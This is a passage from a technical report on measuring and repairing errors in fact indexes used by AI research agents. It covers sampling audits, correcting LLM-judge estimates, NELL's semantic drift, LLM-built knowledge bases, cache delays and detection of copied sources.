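Much of the research on such audits concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of three-part facts, such as "Michael Jordan, performed in, Space Jam". Before checking this fact, a person has to work out whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist of that name. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed people doing this work. Identifying the entity took about 45 seconds, and checking each fact took another 25. Checking several facts about one entity is therefore quicker than checking the same number of facts about different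 entities.

The method is a form of cluster sampling with two stages. The auditor first draws entities at random, with probability proportional to the number of facts about each, so an entity with 200 facts is 100 times more likely to be drawn than one with two. The auditor then checks at most m random facts about each chosen entity. Because the first stage weights entities by size, the plain average of the chosen entities' measured accuracies is an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy.

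Gao and colleagues compared two samples from a graph of 2.65 million facts about films. Checking 174 random facts about 174 entities took 3.53 hours and gave an accuracy of 88%, with a margin of error of 4.85 points. Checking 178 facts about only 24 entities took 1.4 hours and gave 90%, with a margin of 4.97 points. The second sample was almost as precise and took 60% less time.

The time saved by cluster sampling depends on whether errors about the same entity tend to occur together. If the auditor checks m facts per entity, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two facts about the same entity, a cluster sample needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many facts as a simple random sample for the same margin of error. At Gao and colleagues' speeds, checking a simple random sample of 1,825 facts about different entities takes about 35 hours. With five facts per entity and ρ = 0.1, the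 auditor needs 2,555 facts but finishes in about 24 hours. With ρ = 0.3, the auditor needs 4,015 facts and about 38 hours, so the simple random sample is quicker.

Grouping can make an accuracy estimate much less precise, as an audit of medical text shows. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, tested the right-entity check on 11,184 automatic links between phrases in abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. They grouped identical phrases, checked 2,749 links and found an accuracy of 91.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. They report that this took 29% less time than a simple random sample of the same size. But by the formula above, a simple random sample of about 134 links would have given the same margin. Grouping by phrase probably reduced precision so much because a program that links a phrase to the wrong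 entry once will usually do it again. Grouping does, however, let a person correct all the links for one phrase together.

Extraction errors cluster by site in the same way, so 50 facts from one council's site may be little more informative than one. The auditor should calculate the margin of error from the differences between sites, because treating every fact as independent makes the margin look much smaller than it is.

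People can also check fewer facts by letting a program infer whether some of them are correct. *KGEval* (2016) describes a system that picks one fact for people to check, uses its links with other facts to infer whether those are correct, and then picks the next. These inferences are only as reliable as the assumed links between facts.

### Correcting for an automatic judge

Thirty-five hours of checking for one figure is a strong reason to use a language model as the judge. But an imperfect judge gives a biased result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true accuracy, s the share of correct records that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and c the share of wrong records that it catches (its specificity). The judge accepts a share p of all records:

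p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c), and therefore θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 99% of correct records, catches 60% of wrong ones and reports an accuracy of 95%. The corrected figure is (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59, or 93.2%. Out of 1,000 records, about 932 are correct and 68 are wrong. The judge accepts about 923 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones, which add up to the 950 it reports as correct. An accuracy of 95% would mean only 50 wrong records, so correcting the figure by about two points raises the number of errors by over a third.

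The auditor has to estimate s and c from records that people have already checked, which adds uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 wrong records for calibration, the corrected 93.2% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, even if the judge reads the entire index. Checking 200 random records by hand would give a margin of 3.5 points. Finding 100 wrong records by random sampling would require checking nearly 1,500 by hand, and those checks alone would give a margin of 1.3 points. The judge therefore saves little work for estimating overall accuracy unless the operator already has a collection of known errors.

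An auditor can make such a collection by planting errors in correct records, but planted errors may be easier for the judge to catch. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) tested four language models on facts with known answers. The models caught 77% to 94% of the wrong facts in a collection with artificial errors, but 43% to 78% in a graph of sports facts that a program had extracted. If an auditor believes that the judge catches 90% of errors when it really catches 60%, the correction in the example above gives 95.5% instead of 93.2%.

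Those models were poor auditors on their own. On a sample from the general-knowledge graph DBpedia that was 85% accurate, DeepSeek-V3 estimated 47%, mainly because it rejected nearly half of the correct facts. On the sports graph, Llama 3.1 8B missed more than half of the wrong facts, but it also rejected some correct ones. These errors nearly canceled out, so its estimate of 88% was close to the true figure of 91%. Marchesin and colleagues gave the models no documents to consult, so these results don't show how well a model can judge facts when it can read the source page. A model with the page should be better at detecting misread pages and unsupported citations, but it still can't detect a typing error on the page by rereading it.

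Marchesin and colleagues used the models' verdicts more safely. They grouped entities by how accurate the models thought the facts about them were, then had people check a random sample from each group. Errors by the models can make the groups less useful but don't bias the accuracy estimate, which comes only from the people's checks. This method cut the work of checking by between 11% and 54%.

Marchesin and colleagues also tested grouping entities by their number of facts. Gao and colleagues had found higher accuracy among entities with more facts, but Marchesin and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction on the same sports data. This may be because an entity with a single correct fact scores 100%, while one with 20 facts ranks lower if even one is wrong.

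Reusing one calibration for several indexes is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for comparisons between models. Suppose a second index is also 93.2% accurate, but its errors are more plausible, so the judge catches only 30% of them. The judge will accept 97.0% of its records. Correcting that figure with the first index's calibration gives 96.7%, so the second index appears 3.5 points better although the two are equally accurate. The error in c distorts the result more when the divisor, s + c − 1, is small. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the divisor for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. A shared calibration can then rank the worse model first with high confidence. An auditor should therefore calibrate separately for each index and, where the sample is large enough, for each language and type of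 page.

### Separating misread pages from false ones

In 2014, Dong and colleagues at Google described *Knowledge Vault*, an automatically built collection of 1.6 billion candidate facts. The system extracted them from text, tables, page structure and annotations added by site owners. It then combined this evidence with patterns in Freebase, a large public database of facts, to estimate the probability that each candidate was true. About 271 million candidates had a probability of at least 90%. Even if those probabilities were right, as many as 27 million of these facts could have been false.

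A single probability doesn't show where an error came from. If the index wrongly gives 60 homes for 8 Mill Lane, the council may have published 60, or an extractor may have taken the number from the next row. Lowering the council's reputation makes sense only in the first case.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong and colleagues, 2015) separates the two cases by estimating whether a page really states a fact and, separately, whether the fact is true. Its model estimates the first by comparing the output of several extractors. Suppose each of two extractors reports 80% of the facts that a page states and 5% of the candidate facts that it doesn't, and that the odds that the page states "60 homes" start out even. If both extractors report it, the odds become (0.80 / 0.05)², or 256 to 1. If only one does, they become (0.80 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.95), or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

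Suppose instead that the first extractor is unreliable and wrongly reports 40% of the facts that aren't on the page. If no other extractor reports "60 homes", the probability that the page says so falls to 30%. The model then attributes the error mostly to the extractor and hardly lowers its estimate of the council's accuracy. None of these rates is given at the start, so the model estimates extractor quality, source accuracy and the truth of the facts together, revising each in turn.

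Dong and colleagues applied this method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. They found that extraction errors were far more common than errors in the sources. Better extraction has probably changed that balance, but no current index publishes comparable figures. The method also assumes that extractors err independently. Two extractors that use the same language model may misread a table row in the same way, and the method would then wrongly attribute the error to the source.

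### Audits of research agents

Audits of finished reports mostly test the fifth check. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 concerned debates and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A program split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. GPT-5 then judged whether each source supported each statement. A relevant statement counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it. Citation accuracy was the share of citations whose source supported the statement it was attached to. The results for five research modes were:

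| System | Relevant statements unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these figures are doubtful. The text of the study gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's averages imply that each answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support, so nearly all its accurate citations would have to support statements the judge considered irrelevant. For GPT-5 deep research and another You.com mode, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add to exactly 100%, which would be a strange coincidence for two different measures.

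The judge adds further uncertainty, since its verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with people's verdicts on 100 checks. The correlation alone can't be used to correct the percentages, because the formula needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out about 15% of the sources, which their program couldn't open, and they didn't test whether the answers were true.

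A low citation score can also mean that an agent hardly cites anything. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source agents on 50 English research questions. Two scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citations, mainly because they rarely attached a source to a claim. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, scored 55.1 for factuality, ahead of LangChain's agent at 44.6. Ranking agents by citations can therefore give a different order from ranking them by factuality.

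Yu and colleagues examined the agents' steps as well as their answers, again with GPT-5 as the judge. They took 100 reports from each of two research frameworks. In 25 of its reports, Open Deep Research, running GPT-5, made claims that its evidence didn't support, and in 51 it drifted from the user's request. Step-DeepResearch, running Step-3.5-Flash, made unsupported claims in 80 reports and drifted in only 7. Yet the two scored similarly on a standard measure of report quality, at 0.536 and 0.480. GPT-5 may have been lenient toward the framework that used the same model, but the gap between 25 and 80 reports with unsupported claims is large.

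Their search tests also show that a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent checked it properly. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini answered 41 correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its searches free of errors, so at least 22 correct answers came from searches in which the judge found errors. The model stopped searching too early in 75 cases.

*DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, tests whether reports contain the facts that experts expect. Its 100 tasks come from requests by Perplexity's users, and 26 experts helped write an average of 39 criteria for each. The best of seven systems, Perplexity's own research agent running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67.9% for factual accuracy, 64.6% for citations and 90.3% for presentation. Nearly all of the factual criteria give points for including a correct fact, so a report loses as many points for omitting a fact as for getting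 it wrong. The accuracy score therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the system's statements were false.

In *DRACO*, the same system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the top four systems kept the same ranking across judges, although the paper describes the ranking as stable. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points with the Gemini judge and lost to it by 9 with the Claude judge. The Claude judge scored the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but Google's agent only 2 points higher, so it may favor answers from its own model family.

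The largest audit by people is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, which fails the fourth check. A BBC study from February 2025 had found significant problems in 51% of answers, but the drop to 45% doesn't measure progress because the later study used different questions and many more broadcasters.

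| Audit | What one "error" is | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A relevant statement without support in any listed source | GPT-5 | 12.5% to 97.5% of statements |
| Yu and colleagues | A report with claims that its evidence doesn't support | GPT-5 | 25% and 80% of reports |
| *DRACO* | Mostly an expected fact that is missing or wrong | Gemini 3 Pro | Factual accuracy of 39.7% to 67.9% |
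| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | An answer with at least one significant problem | Journalists | 45% of answers |

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies count unsupported statements and others count reports that contain an error. GPT-5 deep research wrote about 142 statements per answer, so an unsupported rate of 12.5% means about 18 unsupported statements in a typical report. Yu and colleagues count by report, and by that measure nearly every such report would contain an error. They found errors in only 25% of a GPT-5 agent's reports, so they must have used a more lenient definition, a better agent, or both. Huang and colleagues also warn that comparisons between benchmarks have to account for settings, model versions and definitions.

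Different definitions don't fully explain why the audits disagree. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' audit, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, its statements were unsupported less often than Perplexity's or Copilot's. Both results may be right, because the broadcasters tested the ordinary assistants and *DeepTRACE* tested research modes. It is harder to reconcile *DeepTRACE*'s finding that 97.5% of Perplexity's statements were unsupported with Perplexity's citation score of 64.6% in *DRACO*. The *DRACO* score is newer, comes from Perplexity itself and measures whether a report cites the sources that experts expected. But the 97.5% figure is also inconsistent with other numbers in *DeepTRACE*, so it is weak evidence against the product.

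An audit is easier to repeat on a fixed collection of pages, like the one in *BrowseComp-Plus*. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave agents frozen web pages for 89 tasks whose answers people had worked out. The agents did about as well with the frozen pages as on the live web. But a fixed collection can't be used for the fourth check, because nothing in it goes out of date during the test.

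## How mistakes spread inside the index and how they are corrected

Programs in an index constantly reuse stored values, so a wrong value that nobody corrects can produce more wrong values. An audit measures how many records are wrong on one day, but it doesn't show what else the index has computed from them.

### How one error becomes many

Suppose the index holds 200 records about Harbour Homes and 50 about Harbour Homes (Northern) Ltd, and entity resolution wrongly merges them. Each record feeds four derived fields: the builder's name shown in results, the builder's total number of homes, its rank among builders, and an embedding that includes its name. The operator now has 250 × 4 = 1,000 values to recheck. Many will be right. For example, the larger company's records probably still show the correct name, but its total and rank now reflect the smaller company's homes as well. At the 25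 seconds per fact that Gao and colleagues measured, checking all 1,000 by hand would take about seven hours.

Undoing the merge can be harder than making it. If the index kept only the merged company, someone has to work out which of the two companies each of the 250 records belongs to. If it also kept the name and registration number from each source page, a program can separate most of the records.

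One faulty extractor can affect many records. Suppose 300 councils publish permits with the same software, and a new extractor reads the application date as the approval date. One run over 100 permits from each council puts 30,000 wrong dates into the index. Comparing the councils won't reveal the problem, because their indexed records all have the same error. But since the errors have one cause, the operator can correct them together.

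A wrong number also affects any value computed from it. In the earlier exa-d example, column C held 93 instead of 12, while B correctly held 8. Yuan and Sridhar also define a column E as B + C, which would be 101 instead of 20. If only C were corrected, E would still be 101.

In these cases the original mistake affects only the values that depend on it, and the operator can in principle list them. The damage is no longer limited in this way when a system uses the facts it has accepted to find or judge new ones.

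### NELL and semantic drift

The best-documented case is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010 to extract facts from the web around the clock. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

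Four programs then looked for more examples. The first learned phrases that surround known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and searched for them in text from 500 million web pages. The second found lists and tables that contained known examples and took the other entries. The third judged a name by its form, for example whether it ended in "college". The fourth looked for rules that connect accepted facts, such as "an athlete in the NBA plays basketball".

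NELL accepted a candidate as a "belief" if one program gave it a probability above 90%, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. It then retrained the programs on the larger set of beliefs and began another pass. This first version never withdrew a belief.

The first program calculated a candidate's probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of learned phrases that matched it. Four matching phrases gave 94%, which was enough for NELL to accept the candidate without support from any other program. The formula treats the phrases as independent evidence, even if NELL learned all four from the same mistaken belief.

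Carlson and colleagues traced one of NELL's errors to its correct classification of cookies as baked goods. From this, NELL learned the phrase "X are enabled in", which people write about browser cookies, and used it to find the candidate "persistent cookies". Another program, which classified names by their form, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good. The designers had relied on the programs making mostly independent errors, but these two had learned from the same classification. The mistake then became a training example. Researchers call it semantic drift when a category moves away from its meaning because mistakes become examples for finding more members.

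Wrong beliefs could also keep out correct ones. NELL rejected a candidate for a category if it already belonged to another category that the researchers had declared incompatible. If "person" and "city" were incompatible and NELL had wrongly accepted a city's name as a person, it could never later accept that name as a city.

To measure the effect, people checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run:

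| Passes | New beliefs | Correct in sample | Implied number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

About 74% of all 242,453 beliefs were correct. The last figure in the sample column, 57%, has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the fall from 90% is far too large to be chance. Spreading errors explain only part of the fall. Carlson and colleagues point out that NELL also found the easiest facts first and needed more accurate programs to find the later ones.

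The decline varied widely between categories. All the sampled record labels were correct in every period. For card games, the share that was correct fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, while the number of new beliefs rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Casino spam had led NELL to accept strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games.

#### What people corrected

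During those 67 days, people only approved or rejected the rules that the fourth program proposed, which took a few minutes at a time. They approved 92%. One rule they rejected would have labeled any blog in the media sector as a New York newspaper. A single rejection prevents every false fact the rule would have produced. Carlson and colleagues suggested having people review suspicious phrases such as "X are enabled in" too, since a person can judge one in seconds.

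Popular Science's *AI Tweets “Little Beetles Is An Arthropod,” and Other Facts* (October 2010) reported that NELL had around 440,000 facts with about 87% accuracy. The 87% may not be comparable with the earlier 74%. Part of the difference may come from human correction, which increased sharply after the hundredth pass.

NELL ran for years after that, and a later version could delete beliefs. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 passes and held 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. Over the first 802 passes, people gave it 85,088 corrections, nearly all marking beliefs as wrong. That is about 1,467 a month, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Project members supplied most of the corrections in the first two years, and website visitors and Twitter followers supplied most of the later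 ones. NELL also used the corrections as training examples, so a single correction could prevent similar errors.

The researchers tested how well NELL read at 12 points in its history. They retrained it on the beliefs it had held at each point, had it extract new facts, and checked about 11,000 of them. Its score improved over the years but stayed below 0.6 out of a possible 1. The score measures how well NELL ranked correct facts above wrong ones, so it can't be compared with the percentages from 2010. Drift therefore didn't ruin the system, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because the researchers had also added new extraction programs and more web pages.

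Some errors survived all of this. NELL correctly listed "quarterback" among positions in sports teams, but it also became highly confident that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", were positions. It had no easy way to discover the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a system like NELL can detect only whether its beliefs are consistent with each other and with what it reads. If it misreads pages in a way that fits its wrong beliefs, it finds no inconsistency.

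### Knowledge bases built with language models

Recent projects have used language models to build collections of facts without reading any web pages. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every named entity in the answers, and so on for ten rounds. This took 18 days, cost about $14,000, and produced 100 million facts about 6.1 million entities.

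An automatic check of 1,000 facts against web searches found 75.5% true and 19.5% false. People who checked 100 facts found 75% true and 14% false. The automatic check couldn't verify the existence of 11.3% of the entities. An invented entity does more damage than one false fact, because the method then collects facts about it. If the unverifiable entities have the average number of facts, they account for about 11 million facts.

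A new version from August 2026 has a much lower error rate. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 to produce 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. People judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 statements true and 2% false, while an automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. The 2% comes from only four statements, so the real share of false ones could be from under 1% to about 5%. If it is 2%, the collection contains about 770,000 false statements.

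These figures also depend on how much context the judge sees. *GPTKB 2.0*, a companion paper (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the automatic judge called only 80% of facts true and 7.7% false when it didn't see the entity's description. For example, a fact about the film *Munich* can look false if it is read as a claim about the city.

The first version had the same problem because it identified entities by name alone. The new version gives each entity a number and a description, and uses a model to check whether a newly mentioned name matches one of the five most similar entities. This removes many duplicates. For the Eurozone, which has 21 members, a version that relied on names listed 365 and the new one lists 30. The new version also uses a newer language model, which probably improved accuracy too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the matching.

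Matching names to entities is still the largest source of error. When the system assigned a new name to an existing entity with a different name, it was wrong in 9 of 100 sampled cases. Hu and colleagues consider immediate merging an advantage because the system then collects later facts about the merged entity. But this also means that after a wrong merge, the system collects later facts about the wrong entity.

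To save money, the system also stores some matching decisions and reuses them. It reuses a decision about an entity only after the same combination of relation and name has led to that entity more than 50 times. All 100 of these reused decisions that the researchers checked were correct. For relations and classes (kinds of thing, such as "film"), it reuses a decision as soon as the name is in the collection. In samples, 11% of merged relations and 13% of merged classes were wrong, and each mistake applies to every later use of the name.

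These error rates are high by the standards of the field. According to *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), the knowledge base YAGO owes part of its success to a validated accuracy above 95%, and Google kept Knowledge Vault out of production partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%. Even 99% accuracy may not be enough if the remaining errors keep causing new ones.

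### A simple growth model

The following model is an illustration, and its rates are assumptions. Suppose an index holds a million facts, of which 20,000, or 2%, are wrong. On each pass, every wrong fact turns 0.3 correct facts wrong on average, and then checks remove a share c of all errors. After n passes the error rate is

2% × (1.3 × (1 − c))^n

If 2% of the facts in an index are wrong and each pass increases the number of errors by 30%, the error rate reaches 2% × 1.3^5 = 7.4% after five passes without checks. Checks that remove 10% of errors per pass hold it to 4.4%. The rate falls only if checks remove more than about 23% of errors per pass. If they remove 40%, it drops to 0.6% after five passes. Checks that skip facts that have just gone wrong have to remove more than 30% of the older errors per pass for the rate to fall.

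Without checks, the model gives an impossible error rate of 102% after 15 passes, so it can't hold for long. It also assumes that the number of facts stays the same. If each pass instead added 0.3 new correct facts for every correct one and 0.3 new wrong facts for every wrong one, without spoiling old facts, the number of errors would grow just as quickly but the error rate would stay at 2%.

The growth rate of NELL's wrong beliefs fell over time. By the estimates in the table above, their total more than tripled in the second period, from about 8,900 to 31,400, but only doubled in the third, to 64,200. At the second period's growth rate, it would have reached about 110,000. NELL added roughly the same number of beliefs in each period, which limited how many wrong ones it could add.

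Errors also vary widely around the average of 0.3. One wrong approval date may affect nothing else, while one bad phrase can produce thousands of false facts. Checks on random facts will mostly find errors like the wrong date. An operator can do much better by checking the values with the most other values depending on them, even if this removes fewer than 23% of all errors. Checks that only compare stored facts with each other may remove hardly any errors, for the reason Mitchell and colleagues give.

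### Tracing and undoing an error

To repair an error, the operator first has to find everything that came from it. This requires provenance, the stored trail from a value back to its source page, fetch time and processing steps. For the Mill Lane record, the trail should include the saved copy of the council's page, the version of the extractor, the decision that matched the builder to a company, and the stored values that went into each derived field. If the operator discovers that one version of the extractor misread dates, they can query for every date that version produced.

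If an index records only some of the steps behind its entries, that record helps people correct only some mistakes. GPTKB 2.0 lets users see which candidates the model considered when it matched a name, so they can examine a wrong merge. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the facts carry no references to sources, so anyone who wants to correct a false one has to look for evidence elsewhere.

The operator then marks the wrong values and everything computed from them as invalid. The faulty program has to be replaced before anything is recomputed, or it will produce the same errors again. The operator then recomputes each invalid value after the values it depends on. In exa-d, this changes only the affected rows and columns, so correcting 30,000 dates doesn't require rebuilding the whole index.

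Circular support makes mistakes harder to remove. In NELL, a phrase could gain acceptance because of a belief, and the belief could later gain support from the phrase. If a program deletes only items that have lost all support, the phrase and the belief will keep each other in place. A safer rule is to keep an item only if some chain of evidence links it to a source page or an example that people supplied, without passing through the deleted item. In the cookies case, the program needs to delete the phrase, because if it deleted only "persistent cookies", it would use the phrase to propose "persistent cookies" again on the next pass.

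Corrections can also spread slowly. In each pass, the later version of NELL reconsidered only the beliefs directly connected to one that had changed. A correction therefore took several passes to reach beliefs several steps away, and the programs could train on those beliefs in the meantime.

#### Versions and separate layers

An operator who saves versions of the index can restore the one from before a faulty run. Doing so also discards every correct update made since then, so it suits errors noticed within hours. For an error that is three weeks old, the saved version is more useful for comparison, because it shows which values the faulty run changed.

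Versions also prevent a half-finished repair from reaching users. Exa's data store keeps a list of the files that make up the current dataset and replaces that list in a single step. If the operator prepares all the corrections before replacing the list, no query will combine a corrected permit with an uncorrected total.

The operator should keep agents' conclusions separate from source evidence. Suppose an agent concludes from the merged records that Harbour Homes is the county's largest builder, and the system stores this as an ordinary record. Another agent may find it and treat it as confirmation of the claim. If the odds that the claim is true were 4 to 1, an independent source of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 1, or from 80% to 94%. The stored conclusion should leave the odds at 4 to 1, because it came from the same records. The system should store it in a separate table,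 with a list of the records behind it, so that agents don't count it as a source and a program can withdraw it when those records change.

Customers who copied a wrong record need to hear about the correction too. If the operator just deletes the record, a customer's program may not notice. It is better for the operator to leave a dated notice under the same record number, with the reason and any replacement, and to include the notice in the next list of changes. The operator's own programs can also check the notice to avoid adding the record again from an old copy of the page.

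### How long a correction takes to arrive

Correcting a page doesn't immediately correct the search results for it. Cloudflare's Search for Agents, which lets agents search a single site, refreshes its index every 24 hours by default. According to GeekRadar, a separate setting keeps search results for 48 hours so that the service can reuse them for similar questions.

Suppose Cloudflare updates its index of the council's site at 8 a.m. on Monday, and at 9 a.m. the council changes "approved" to "withdrawn" on the Mill Lane page. For the next 23 hours, agents that search the site will still get the old passage. If an agent searches at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the service may store the result and reuse it until 7 a.m. on Thursday.

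GeekRadar warns that it would be misleading to add the two settings together and promise a correction within 72 hours. The wait may be much shorter. Cloudflare's documentation, *Similarity cache*, explains that each stored result is tied to particular passages and clears when those passages change or disappear, so Tuesday's update at 8 a.m. should remove the old result. The wait can also be longer, for example if the crawler fails to fetch the page on Tuesday.

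Tying results to passages helps less if the council announces the withdrawal on a new page and leaves the old one unchanged. By Cloudflare's description, the stored result then stays until its 48 hours are up. Even after that, a search may return both the approval and the withdrawal, and the agent has to work out which is current.

Until June 2026, the parent product, AI Search, stored responses for a fixed 30 days. Cloudflare's *Control AI Search similarity cache freshness* (2026) announced that the default is now 48 hours and that owners can choose anything from 10 minutes to six days. Owners can also clear all stored responses at once, but this doesn't change the index. If the council clears them before updating the index, AI Search will retrieve the old passage for the next question and store a response based on it again. AI Search can update the index as often as every 15 minutes, according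 to Cloudflare.

Other services leave more of this work to their customers. Algolia, which sells search software, warns that stored responses may still refer to old results after the index changes, so customers have to clear those responses by hand. Kapa, whose service answers questions from a company's documents and chats, checks conversations in the messaging app Slack every six hours, but only those from the last seven days. If somebody corrects an answer in an older conversation, Kapa misses the correction. Customers therefore need to know which changes a refresh can miss and whether old results remain afterward, as well as how often the index is refreshed.

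### What repair cannot reach

Correcting the index doesn't change a report that an agent has already delivered. The neighbor may have read that the Mill Lane permit is still in force, and a bank may have lent money to the wrong Harbour Homes. The operator also can't correct files that customers have downloaded, or remove a false claim from a language model trained on those files.

The operator can at least warn readers if it logs which records went into each report. When the index shows that the council has withdrawn the permit, a program can find every report that used the permit and notify its readers. Many customers won't want the operator to keep this log, and in those cases the agent's developer or the customer has to keep it.

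A log of this kind misses reports that are wrong because they omit something. If a list of large builders left out Harbour Homes because the index had split the company into two records, the log for that list might include neither record. To find such reports, the operator or customer has to save the original question, run it again on the corrected index and compare the answers. This is affordable for a database query but much more expensive for a research agent, whose answer may also change for unrelated reasons. If a customer has published the faulty report on the web, a crawler can bring the error back into the index by adding the report as an apparently new source.

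## False, copied and machine-written sources

Even if an index stores every page exactly and extracts every value correctly, its records will be wrong wherever the pages are wrong. Suppose the council gives Harbour Homes permission for 40 homes at 8 Mill Lane, but a local newspaper reports 60 and two property websites repeat the newspaper's number. The index now has three pages that give 60 and one that gives 40, so an agent that goes by the majority will report 60.

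### Counting copies as sources

Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, because the probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512 and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. If two of the sources copied the third, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. The same is true if just one source copied another, because those two always agree and form a majority.

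Unanimous agreement is even more misleading. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, three independent sources that agree are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 / 0.520), while three copies of one source are right 80% of the time. An agent that mistakes copies for independent sources will therefore estimate a 1.5% chance of error when the actual chance is 20%.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and Dong, 2009) noted that false information spreads easily from site to site, and that nobody yet had a way to detect dependence between sources across the whole web.

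### How programs detect copying

A shared error is the strongest sign of copying, because a fact has one correct value and many possible wrong ones. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong values, they will give the same wrong value for only 0.4% of facts (10 × 0.02²). If one source instead copies 80% of its entries from the other, they will share a wrong value for about 16% of facts. Copying therefore makes a shared error about 40 times as likely, but a shared correct value only 1.2 times as likely (77% against 64%). About 20 shared correct values are needed to provide as much evidence of copying as one shared error.

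*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that checking for shared errors fails to detect copying when sites copy from a good source, since there are few errors to share. When that source does make a mistake, the copies repeat it, and the index has no earlier shared errors to identify them as copies. The copying may also be indirect, as when several sites take a claim from the same source or one site copies another's copy.

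Publication times can help show who copied whom, but an index usually records only when its crawler fetched each page. If the crawler visits a property website every hour and a newspaper once a week, an article the website copied from the newspaper may look older than the original.

Near-identical text is the easiest sign of copying to check, because an operator already compares texts to remove duplicates, but rewording hides it. A reworded article will normally still give the same number of homes, so if that number is wrong, the shared error remains as a sign of copying.

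Truth-discovery methods use these signs to choose between conflicting values. A basic version gives all sources equal weight at first and picks the best-supported value for each fact. It then rates each source by how often it gave those values, and repeats both steps using the new ratings. *Data Fusion* (2015) adds a step that looks for signs of copying in the values that sources share, and reports a significant gain in accuracy in a case study. The program has to redo this step every round because the shared values it counts as errors can change when it updates which values it accepts as true.

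In the Mill Lane conflict, discounting copied sources can reverse the program's answer. If there are ten equally likely wrong values, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the value it gives by 10A / (1 − A). That is 40 for a source that is right 80% of the time and 190 for one that is right 95% of the time. If the newspaper and the two websites are each right 80% of the time and the council 95%, treating all four as independent gives odds of 40³ to 190, or about 337 to 1, in favor of 60 homes. Discounting the two copies changes the odds to 190 to 40, or nearly 5 to 1, in favor of 40 homes. The result also depends on whether the program has separated pages it misread from pages that are false.

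### When an error comes back as confirmation

A wrong value in an index can produce further wrong values. Errors can also spread through the open web, where the operator can't trace or delete the copies. A system publishes an error, other sites repeat it, and a crawler collects the repetitions, which then look like support for the original claim.

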